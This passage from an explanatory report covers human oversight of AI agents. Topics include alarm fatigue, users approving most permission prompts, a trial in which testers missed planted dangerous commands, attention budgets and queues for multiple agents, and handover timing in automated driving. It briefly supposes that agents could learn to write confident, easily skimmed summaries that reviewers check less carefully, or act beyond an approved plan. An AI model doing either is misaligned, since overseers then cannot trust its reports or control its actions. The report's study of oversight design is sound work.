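Half of the full classifier's alarms would be real if about one action in 200 were dangerous. For the filter alone, the rate would have to be about one in 12. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, 2% of the full classifier's alarms would be real. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) noted that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds have this problem. Designers often make it worse by setting thresholds low to miss as little as possible.

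### The cry-wolf effect

People respond less often, or more slowly, to a warning system that has given many false alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) describes an experiment in which 138 students did a demanding task while being interrupted by alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75% were real. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none.

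Matching the share in this way is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell which alarms are real. If 30% are real and a person responds to a random 30%, they make the right decision 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). They would be right 70% of the time if they ignored every alarm. Ignoring them all is therefore sensible if a missed danger does no more harm than a needless response, but not if it could lead to a company losing its database.

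*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested whether it helps if people can check alarms. Participants did mental arithmetic in a simulated chemical plant while an alarm system flagged faulty containers. In the first experiment, they had no way to verify an alarm. When 10% of alarms were real, participants responded to about 16% of all alarms by the second half of the session. When at least 70% were real, they responded to nearly all alarms. Among the 35 participants for whom half or fewer of the alarms were real, 16 ignored more than 90% of all alarms.

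In the second experiment, participants could look up the true state of a container, which took about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were real, people checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. They did worse (87%) when 90% of alarms were real, because they often trusted the alarm without checking. But checking took time away from the arithmetic. When half or fewer of the alarms were real, people averaged 61 correct answers, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Making the check take 14 seconds changed little, but in a fourth experiment, the result depended on how much other work people had.

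Field data from air traffic control also suggest that the effect isn't inevitable. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 497 alerts about aircraft on conflicting paths, 47% of which were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore the true ones or respond to them late. They often acted before the alert sounded, so they were evidently following the traffic themselves.

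Someone approving a coding agent's actions is usually in a situation closer to the first experiment. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a file called setup.py. The command looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

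### The vigilance decrement

People also get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, even if there are no false alarms. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace this research to laboratory studies that Mackworth published from 1948. The decline typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it occurring in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but its cause remains in dispute.

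A reviewer's detection rate can fall for two reasons, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate*. Suppose a reviewer at first refuses 80% of dangerous actions and 10% of harmless ones. If the reviewer later refuses 50% and 2%, they can still tell the two apart about as well as before, but they need stronger evidence to refuse. If they later refuse 50% and still 10%, they have become worse at telling them apart. The standard measure of this ability, d′, is the difference between the two rates after each is converted to a position on a normal curve. It stays at about 2.1 in the first case and falls to 1.3 in the second. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes an argument that much of the decline is of the first kind and comes from motivation and effort.

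The vigilance decrement is most relevant to human-gated systems, where a person has to watch an agent continuously. An approval prompt alerts the reviewer, so nobody has to watch for it, but after reviewing dozens of harmless commands, the reviewer may still fail to notice a harmful one.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospital staff can become desensitised to alarms when they hear too many, including correct ones that require no action. An international standard for medical alarms associates this desensitisation, known as alarm fatigue, with a "delayed, inadequate, inappropriate, or absent" response. In adult intensive care, devices produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, or one every 1.8 minutes, and more than 80% need no action, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*.

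An alarm can be accurate and still need no action. A monitor may correctly report that a patient's oxygen has dropped, but the level often recovers within seconds. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites an average of 950 to 987 alarms per patient per day, of which 71% were valid and 15% were false. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that other studies found 86 to 99.5% of patient monitor alarms were false, so the figures depend heavily on the equipment and on what counts as false. These figures measure the load on staff, but don't show how much each extra alarm reduces the chance of a response.

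Approval rules for agents have a similar problem. A rule that requires approval for every network request may detect those requests perfectly and still waste the user's attention, because most of them need no human decision. The designer would have to change which actions require approval, since a more accurate detector wouldn't help.

A person who approves an agent's actions all day may experience these effects at once. If they start to miss dangerous actions, their catch rate alone won't show whether they have learned to distrust the prompts, have been watching for too long, or have answered too many.

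### What users approve

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous action and nothing else would approve 99.9%. Users may also reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. Still, the contrast shows that users are willing to disagree with the agent about things they can judge.

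Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as reading sensitive files or running privileged commands, without close review. The share was similar (61%) among developers who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents.

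Many users also turn the questions off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks disabled. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how risky this is. But a person who never sees the prompts can't use them to catch mistakes. For that reason, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that developers shouldn't treat repeated approval as evidence that a user wants the agent to decide alone. The user may only be tired or under pressure to finish.

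### The trial with 1,053 testers

Approval rates can't show how many dangerous commands people miss, so Anthropic also ran a trial in which it planted some. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

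The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 5%. This is the relevant catch rate for a designer who wants a person to review whatever the classifier passes, and it is much lower than 13.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people and don't track how anyone's answers changed with fatigue. If the testers who approved everything quickly were also the most likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the drop is due to differences between testers rather than fatigue.

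There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic sells the product that the trial's results favour. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose and may not have known which parts of it were valuable. The trial also reports no false-alarm rates for the testers or the classifier, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. (The classifier's 0.4% false-alarm rate comes from an earlier test on other actions.) However, the gap is so large that even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch less than half as many as the classifier.

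The earlier comparison of flagged sessions (serious harm in 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with auto mode) has the advantage of coming from real work. But users choose their own mode, and the percentages leave out every session that Anthropic's safety systems didn't flag. If those systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and one in 300 auto mode sessions, serious harm would be more common in auto mode overall.

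People can do much better when the conditions are easier. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven and refused only about 6% of the actions that the task required. The prompts described each action in plain language, more than a third of them deserved a refusal, and the whole study took about 11 minutes, so there was little time to tire. How often people blocked an overreach also depended on the action. Only 21% of this group let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling, but 88% let it make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which could do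 little harm.

Reviewers can also miss errors while paying attention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed defects that made a visible check fail, but when a defect passed the checks, they often missed it and remained confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. Rest wouldn't necessarily have helped them, because they lacked a test that could expose the error.

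### Losing the skill to judge

The effects described so far should wear off after a break, but a reviewer's skill may also decline over months. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who hand their work to an agent get less practice at it and become worse at noticing when the agent has done it badly. Their argument extends Bainbridge's (1983) "irony of automation", the idea that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. If developers treat a tired user's approval as a sign of good work, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that users check less carefully.

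Their paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation, from chatbots and from users' own accounts. They also discuss the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to follow and authorise as they happen.

Anthropic, however, found that experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often than new ones, which suggests that they keep watching after they stop approving each action. But their turns may be longer or harder, which would give them more reasons to interrupt. Most interruptions may also have little to do with danger. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to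 run a risky or destructive command. A user can therefore be good at keeping an agent on task and still approve a command that deletes the wrong data.

### A threshold for a person who tires

If a person's catch rate falls as they answer more prompts, a lower threshold can mean that they get more requests but catch fewer dangers. The table is based on a reviewer who catches 17% of the real dangers in the first 50 alarms of a day and 5% after that, as in the tester trial. The numbers of alarms and dangers are invented, and the dangers are spread evenly through the day. As in the earlier examples, each alarm takes two minutes to answer and each uncaught error takes 40 minutes to repair.

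| Alarms sent | Real dangers among them | Dangers caught | Minutes spent answering | Repair minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | 10 | 1.7 | 40 | 68 |
| **50** | 14 | 2.4 | 100 | 95 |
| **100** | 16 | 1.8 | 200 | 70 |
| **200** | 18 | 1.4 | 400 | 58 |

With 200 alarms, the agent flags almost twice as many real dangers as with 20, but the reviewer catches fewer of them. Going from 50 alarms to 200 adds four real dangers to the original 14, but the reviewer now tires before reaching about ten of those 14.

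The reviewer catches the most errors with 50 alarms, but only the strictest threshold saves more time than it takes. Under the catch-rate formula, a question asked at a catch rate of 17% is worthwhile only if the chance of error exceeds 29% (0.05/0.17). Half of the first 20 alarms are real, which is above that minimum, but only 13% of the next 30 are. Once the catch rate falls to 5%, the minimum reaches 100%, so no question is worth asking.

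The formula treats each question separately, so it omits the harm that one question does to the answers that follow. A designer can account for this harm by estimating the total number of catches at several thresholds, as in the table, and choosing among them. The figures probably understate the case for asking rarely. If half of all alarms are real, the cry-wolf research suggests that people will take them more seriously than the testers took their prompts, so the catch rate for the first 20 may be higher than 17%.

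### Fewer prompts, grouped review and rotation

Cutting the number of prompts doesn't guarantee better answers. In a second group in Yan's study, a model approved eight of the 11 necessary actions and passed the other three to the user, along with all seven that went too far. The share of prompts that deserved a refusal rose from 39% to 70%, but people blocked 53.9% of the actions that went too far, no more than the first group, which had seen every action. The test may have been too short for the first group to tire, in which case there was little fatigue for fewer prompts to reduce.

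A third group wrote their own rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140. This postponed most decisions, and they then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Their overall blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who were asked to approve every action. Yan assigned some of the third group after the random assignment had ended, and the study doesn't explain why the group was more lenient.

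Another remedy is to group several actions into one review. Some systems ask the user to approve a plan instead of every step. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a unit of work and then showing all the changes together, which makes it easier to see how they relate. This suits edits that the user can reverse, but the review comes too late for a payment or a deletion. If the user approves only a plan, the agent may later do something that the plan doesn't mention.

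Grouped review can also give people something concrete to check. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs (displays of what changed in the code) were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review. This is a correlation, and careful people may do both, but it fits what Manzey and colleagues found when participants could verify an alarm. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

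Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, moving people between tasks, and dividing long or high-stakes work among several reviewers. In the example above, four people who each answered 50 of the 200 alarms would catch about 3.1 dangers instead of 1.4, if each started with a 17% catch rate. They would still spend 400 minutes to save 122, so rotation is worthwhile only if the errors do more harm than in the example. A developer working alone has no one to rotate with, and the tester trial doesn't show whether a break would restore the catch rate. An employer could use planted errors to decide when someone needs a rest, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge performance.

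## Budgets and queues when one person serves many agents

When one person supervises several agents, a question from one can delay the answers to the others, even if the person never tires. This already happens in programming. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once, most often three. Some would return to an agent and find it had been waiting for an answer to a question they hadn't seen.

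Long and colleagues gave 16 developers two small projects, one with ordinary coding tools and one with an added dashboard that helped plan the work and showed which agents needed attention. With the dashboard, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and developers finished 63% more tasks per minute. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The sessions lasted only 20 minutes and didn't require anyone to review code, so the study doesn't show whether people supervised the extra agents well.

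### What a budget can limit

A budget for human attention can limit four different things:

- **The number of requests:** This is easy to count and enforce, but a quick approval uses as much of the budget as a long repair.
- **Minutes of human work:** This reflects the workload better, but nobody knows in advance how long a request will take.
- **Context switches:** This protects people who have other work to do. Suppose each switch costs three minutes. Twelve two-minute approvals spread over a day then take 60 minutes, while a single 24-minute repair takes 27.
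- **Requests waiting at once:** This keeps the backlog short, but when the list is full, the next agent has to stop or carry on alone.

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested the first kind of limit on eight language models doing customer-service tasks with simulated users. They also measured the effort of answering, counting a clear question that only the user could answer as one unit and a confusing, unnecessary one as up to three. Limiting agents to between one and three questions per task reduced this effort by 36 to 73%, and the agents kept 86 to 94% of their task score with unlimited questions. However, each simulated user had only one agent, so agents never competed for a user's attention.

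The period a limit covers also matters, because a workload that balances over a month can still overwhelm someone on a particular day. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) therefore limits how many cases each expert receives in each batch, such as a day's work. The limit should also account for reviewers catching a smaller share of problems as they tire, which *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) includes in its model.

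### The price of attention

Under a fixed budget, each question takes time to answer and also uses a place that another question could have had. The designer can account for this by assigning a value to the person's attention and letting an agent ask only when the expected benefit exceeds that value.

Suppose three agents share a person who can answer six two-minute questions in an afternoon. The table shows how much repair time each possible question would save on average.

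| | Expected minutes saved by each question |
|---|---|
| **Payments agent** | 30, 18, 12, 9 |
| **Coding agent** | 10, 6, 3, 1 |
| **Drafting agent** | 4, 2, 1, 1 |

Eight of these questions would save more than the two minutes they take, but the person can answer only six. If the designer has agents ask only questions that would save more than five minutes, six remain, saving 85 minutes in total. If each agent instead has a quota of two questions, the total is only 70 minutes. The drafting agent uses part of its quota on a question that saves two minutes, while the payments agent has to skip one that would save 12.

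The designer doesn't know the afternoon's questions in advance, but can use past records to set a minimum expected time saving for each question. The designer raises this minimum until the expected number of requests fits the budget. The minimum then replaces the answering time in the earlier rule. If it is five minutes, an agent facing a possible 40-minute error should ask when its chance of error exceeds 12.5%, instead of 5%. If some questions take longer to answer than others, the minimum should be set per minute of human time.

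Applying ThriftyDAgger's 1% rule to each robot separately would also give every robot the same quota, whatever it was doing. But a price works only if agents estimate their benefits accurately and on the same scale, which quotas don't require. If the drafting agent overstated its savings tenfold, its best question would appear to save 40 minutes instead of four, and would go ahead of the payment question worth 30. A designer can guard against this by combining a shared price with a maximum for each agent.

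The same problem arises with several experts, because the system has to learn who is good at what without overloading the best of them. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) studies how to learn this during use, with a long-run limit on each person's or model's workload.

### Fleet-DAgger

Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied how to share a few supervisors among many robots that run the same policy. At every time step, their method does the following:

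1. Give each robot a priority score.
2. Keep each supervisor with their current robot until a minimum time has passed, and for longer if the robot's priority is still high.
3. Send any free supervisor to the unassisted robot with the highest score.
4. Leave robots with a score of zero alone, even if a supervisor is free.

The minimum time keeps supervisors from constantly switching between robots with similar scores. The researchers' own ranking usually starts with robots that can't continue, such as one that has fallen over, followed by robots that are uncertain what to do and then those at risk of failing.

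To compare rankings, they defined the return on human effort as

(M/N) × R / (1 + H)

where M is the number of supervisors, N the number of robots, R the total reward (one point for each completed task) and H the human time used, in hundreds of time steps. If 100 robots with ten supervisors complete 4,000 tasks using 19,900 steps of human time, the return is 0.1 × 4,000/200 = 2.

This measure can favour a fleet that does very little. If the same robots completed only 100 tasks but used no human time, the return would be 0.1 × 100/1 = 10. A designer should therefore also look at the number of completed tasks.

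Hoque and colleagues did report both. They simulated 100 robots and ten supervisors on three tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four legs, and turning a cube in a robotic hand. Their ranking completed more of all three tasks than the alternatives, which included versions of EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times as high. But it needed more resets on the cube task. The researchers suspect the task was too hard for the robots to do alone, so resetting them quickly gave them more chances to drop the cube.

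The simulated supervisors were trained programs that could switch robots instantly. In a test with four real arms and two people, the advantage was small. One likely reason is that people often chose arbitrarily between equally good actions, so the policy became uncertain even where it needed no help.

### Looking for the answer before asking

Fleet-DAgger scores each robot separately, but the best order can depend on what the other agents need. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) studied agents that lack a piece of information and can either ask a shared person or search past records for it. In one example, task A is urgent, and there is a 75% chance that the records contain its answer. Task B is less urgent, and the chance is 10%. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C, whose answer isn't in the records, the person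 should start with B. A's agent can search in the meantime and will probably succeed, which leaves the person free to answer C.

Wang and colleagues' method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other by sharing a person, and includes these delays in the decision. They tested it with language agents that handled four purchases at a time and shared a scripted person, who was available either always or in only a quarter of periods. In the setting where the person was rarely available and searches carried a high penalty, each search had a penalty of 1.5 units and a 24% chance of success. Success would spare the agent's own task 4.5 units (four periods of waiting and the penalty for an answer). The average benefit per search was therefore 1.08 units, so an agent that considered only itself wouldn't search. But a successful search also shortens the wait for the other agents. When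 the agents counted that benefit, they searched 3.6 times and asked three questions per group of tasks, instead of asking four questions and never searching.

This reduced total cost by 11% on average, though the result varied widely across the ten groups. In the other three settings, where the person was always available or searching added little to that cost, the reduction was at most 2.5%. In simulations, the reduction grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

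An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, even if that means asking more questions, because the person can answer while it works. Wang and colleagues also recommend letting agents keep searching for the answer after they ask, and withdraw the question if they find it.

### How waiting times grow

A budget that fits on average can still leave agents waiting, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. In the simplest standard model of a queue, requests arrive independently at random, answering times vary randomly around an average, and one operator takes requests in order. If λ requests arrive per hour and the operator can clear μ per hour, the mean time from request to resolution is

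1/(μ − λ) hours

When an operator can clear 30 requests an hour and 20 arrive per hour, the mean time from a request's arrival to its completion is 6 minutes. When 28 arrive per hour, it is 30 minutes, so a 40% increase in requests makes the time five times as long. At 30 or more per hour, the backlog keeps growing.

*Queue & AI* (2026) calculates the wait before a person starts on a task by multiplying three factors: congestion, variability and average working time. An operator who receives 28 requests an hour and spends an average of two minutes on each is busy 93% of the time. That is 14 times as long as the operator is idle, so the congestion factor is 14. The variability factor is 1 in the simple model, so the average wait is 14 × 1 × 2 = 28 minutes, followed by two minutes of answering. If every request took exactly two minutes, the variability factor would be one half and the wait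 would fall to 14 minutes. Two such operators taking 56 requests an hour from one shared queue would resolve each request in about 15.5 minutes on average, including the wait, compared with 30 minutes if each had a separate queue of 28 requests an hour.

A queue makes asking less valuable because the agent loses time while it waits and its request delays the ones behind it. The table assumes that an agent loses the equivalent of 0.1 minutes of work for each minute it waits, as in the earlier example where an hour's delay lost six minutes. The total loss from asking includes the two minutes of answering time.

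| Requests per hour | Mean time to resolution | Waiting added by one more request, across all agents | Price of asking | Ask about a 40-minute error if its chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | 6 minutes | 18 minutes | 3.8 minutes | 9.5% |
| **25** | 12 minutes | 72 minutes | 9.2 minutes | 23% |
| **28** | 30 minutes | 450 minutes | 47 minutes | Never worth asking |

At 28 requests an hour, an additional request waits 30 minutes itself and adds 420 minutes to the waits of others. An agent that counted only its own delay would estimate the burden of a request at five minutes instead of 47 and ask far too often. But if all the agents use the higher estimate, they ask less, the queue shortens, and the burden of each request falls. The designer therefore has to find a load at which the benefit of the least valuable request is about equal to the burden it creates.

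A late answer may also be useless. *SARC* (2026) proposes treating an action as denied if no operator can respond while it can still be undone. Its test for whether a queue is too slow uses the average wait, which can be misleading. With 20 requests an hour, the mean time to resolution is six minutes, but 19% of requests take more than ten minutes, and that share rises to 72% with 28 requests an hour.

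### Thresholds that follow the backlog

A system that has access to the queue length can adjust its threshold for asking a human as the queue changes. With ten requests waiting, a new one will take about 22 minutes to resolve, while with none it will take two. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) calculate a threshold for each queue length. A language model passes a question to an expert only if the expected cost of its own error exceeds the combined cost of the review and the future delays it will cause.

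The system also has to learn how accurate the model is, but it finds out whether an answer was right only when an expert reviews it. It therefore starts with a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy and consults experts more often at first. In a test on medical questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts could clear each request before the next arrived, but greatly improved decisions when they couldn't. The method assumes that experts are always right, however long the queue.

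*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) reaches a similar result for a team of experts, and adds periods in which the AI becomes less reliable. When the queue is longer, the system should ask for help at a higher level of risk. When the AI is less reliable, it should ask at a lower level, provided the additional errors matter more than the additional congestion. The paper also shows that no threshold can compensate for too few staff. If safety rules require human review of 35 cases an hour and the team can handle only 30, the backlog will grow until the organisation hires more people, takes on less work or skips required reviews.

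### When many agents ask at once

The simple queue model treats requests from different agents as independent. But if a shared password expires, 50 coding agents might all ask for the new one within a minute. An operator who clears 30 requests an hour needs 100 minutes to answer them. If 20 ordinary requests also arrive every hour, the backlog shrinks by only ten an hour and takes about five hours to clear. A designer who looked only at the average load over a month might miss this risk.

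A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused a surge of this kind for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Its vehicles treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some of the resulting delays added to street congestion.

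In a later filing to a California regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and some vehicles stood at intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. It recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, but some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The filing doesn't include the number of requests or the response times.

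Staffing figures don't fill this gap. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or about one for every 43. The assistants answer requests and don't watch the vehicles continuously, so their workload depends on how often the vehicles send them. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), none of the seven companies a US senator questioned, including Waymo, disclosed how often remote assistants intervene.

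Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and says they worked in smaller outages. The number of requests one event can produce grows with the fleet, so a rule that works for a few dozen vehicles may overwhelm the staff overseeing several hundred. Since the outage, Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that vehicles there need to send fewer requests.

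Other systems could likewise group requests with a common cause and ask a person to deal with the cause once. This saves a lot of time, but one wrong answer then affects every agent in the group. *Calm Agent* (2026) warns that grouping can also delay urgent decisions.

### Varying the budget and reserving capacity

The right budget changes during the day. When fewer people are on duty at night, agents should give each interruption more weight, and some questions can wait until morning. If an interruption counts as ten minutes of lost work at night and three in the morning, an agent should postpone its question when waiting would lose less than seven minutes of work. Wang and colleagues note that when staffing is tight, the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust the thresholds at which its customer-service agents pass cases to people.

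A fleet that is still learning needs a larger budget than one that has finished training, especially if the robots share a policy, because one correction can then improve all of them. The order in which supervisors handle requests may also change. At the start of training, supervisors following Hoque and colleagues' ranking ignore robots that have fallen over and steer the others, since a robot with a poor policy would probably soon fall again. As the policy improves, each additional example helps less, and the budget can shrink.

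When the stakes are high, a designer should set aside time for mandatory approvals before calculating a price for other requests. If an operator's target load is 20 requests an hour and five are mandatory, the price has to limit the others to 15.

Urgent requests also need to go first. Suppose two of the 28 requests an hour in the earlier example are urgent. If the operator always takes urgent requests as soon as they finish the current one, the mean time to resolve an urgent request falls from 30 minutes to four, while the mean for the other 26 rises only to 32. But this works only if urgent requests are rare and the operator can finish each request quickly. An operator steering a robot through a 15-minute repair can't help with an urgent request during that time, and in an emergency many requests may be urgent at once.

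The power cut shows why a company should keep some staff free for such cases. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 31 calls from the city's emergency dispatchers to Waymo's hotline for first responders. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A stopped Waymo vehicle also delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, though the city's records don't show whether the vehicle was waiting for a remote assistant. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo told a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors in March 2026 that the surge in assistance requests had slowed its hotline too. Waymo said it had since created a system for prioritising problems, but declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to vehicles.

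Reserved staff may have little to do on an ordinary day, and a large enough event can still overwhelm them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each person and level of risk. If requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. An agent drafting a report can pause safely, but a vehicle must first find somewhere to stop that doesn't block the road.

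## Timing the handover and returning control

A correct call for help can still come too late, even if nobody else is in the queue. The person has to notice the call, work out what is happening, decide what to do and do it. If taking over needs eight seconds and the repair another two, a call five seconds before the damage comes too late to prevent it. Diff-DAgger's call as the charger began to slip could have prevented the fall only if someone had taken the controls in time.

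### Takeover times in automated driving

Much of the evidence on this delay comes from cars that drive themselves until they meet a situation they can't handle. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all of them in driving simulators. It covered 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers under one set of conditions. Takeover time ran from the request, or from the event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72.

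The table shows how much the average changed when a study compared two conditions directly.

| Change in conditions | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| **Holding a device in the hand** | +1.33 seconds |
| **Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task** | +1.19 seconds |
| **Looking at something hands-free, instead of no other task** | +0.29 seconds |
| **A sound or vibration, instead of only a visual request** | −1.41 seconds |
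| **Second takeover, instead of the first** | −1.00 seconds |
| **More time available** | +1.35 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each. The last row shows that drivers take longer to respond when they are given more time, so these times don't measure how fast people can react. The slowest average came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

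A fast takeover isn't necessarily a good one, since a driver who swerves after one second may not have looked at the next lane. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that the analysis covered how long drivers took to take over, not how well they drove afterwards.

They also warn that some drivers take much longer than average, and that collisions happen among these drivers. Suppose takeover times average three seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. One driver in 100 would then need more than eight seconds. The standard deviation also tended to rise with the average (correlation 0.82), so conditions that slow the typical driver probably slow the slowest drivers even more.

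A designer should base the warning time on slow responders, who need earlier warnings. But predictions are less certain the further ahead a system has to make them, so earlier warnings usually mean more false alarms.

### The transition demand in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without further input from the driver. It applies on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. When the system needs the driver, it issues a "transition demand" and goes on driving:

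1. At the start, it gives a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, and suspends any entertainment on the car's own displays.
2. Within four seconds, it escalates the warning. Unless the car is stationary, this must include something the driver can feel.
3. If the driver still hasn't responded, it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", no earlier than ten seconds after the start. It turns on the hazard lights and brings the car to a stop in the safest place it can reach.

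After a severe failure, the manoeuvre may begin immediately. If a collision is imminent, the system has to brake or swerve by itself, because there is no time to hand over.

For events the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if nobody responds. A car that holds 130 km/h for ten seconds while it waits for a response covers 361 metres. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s², the most the system should normally aim for in this manoeuvre, takes another nine seconds and 163 metres, so the demand must come at least 524 metres before the exit. For unexpected events, such as missing lane markings, the system must issue the demand as soon as it detects them, which may leave less time.

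Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in nearly all the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, but some drivers will need longer. A handheld phone also stays on despite the rule about displays, and using one slowed takeovers more than looking at something hands-free did.

The system has to check that the driver is available before it needs them. It counts the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds. If the driver counts as unavailable, the system warns them, and it issues a transition demand if the warning has gone on for 15 seconds. During a demand, taking hold of the wheel is not enough to end automated control. The system must also confirm that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking mainly at the road ahead. This avoids a moment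 when neither the car nor the driver is driving.

Newer rules cover cars that may not need a driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulation for fully autonomous driving systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), Regulation 157 would not apply to lane-keeping systems approved under the regulation for automated driving systems.

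### When nobody answers

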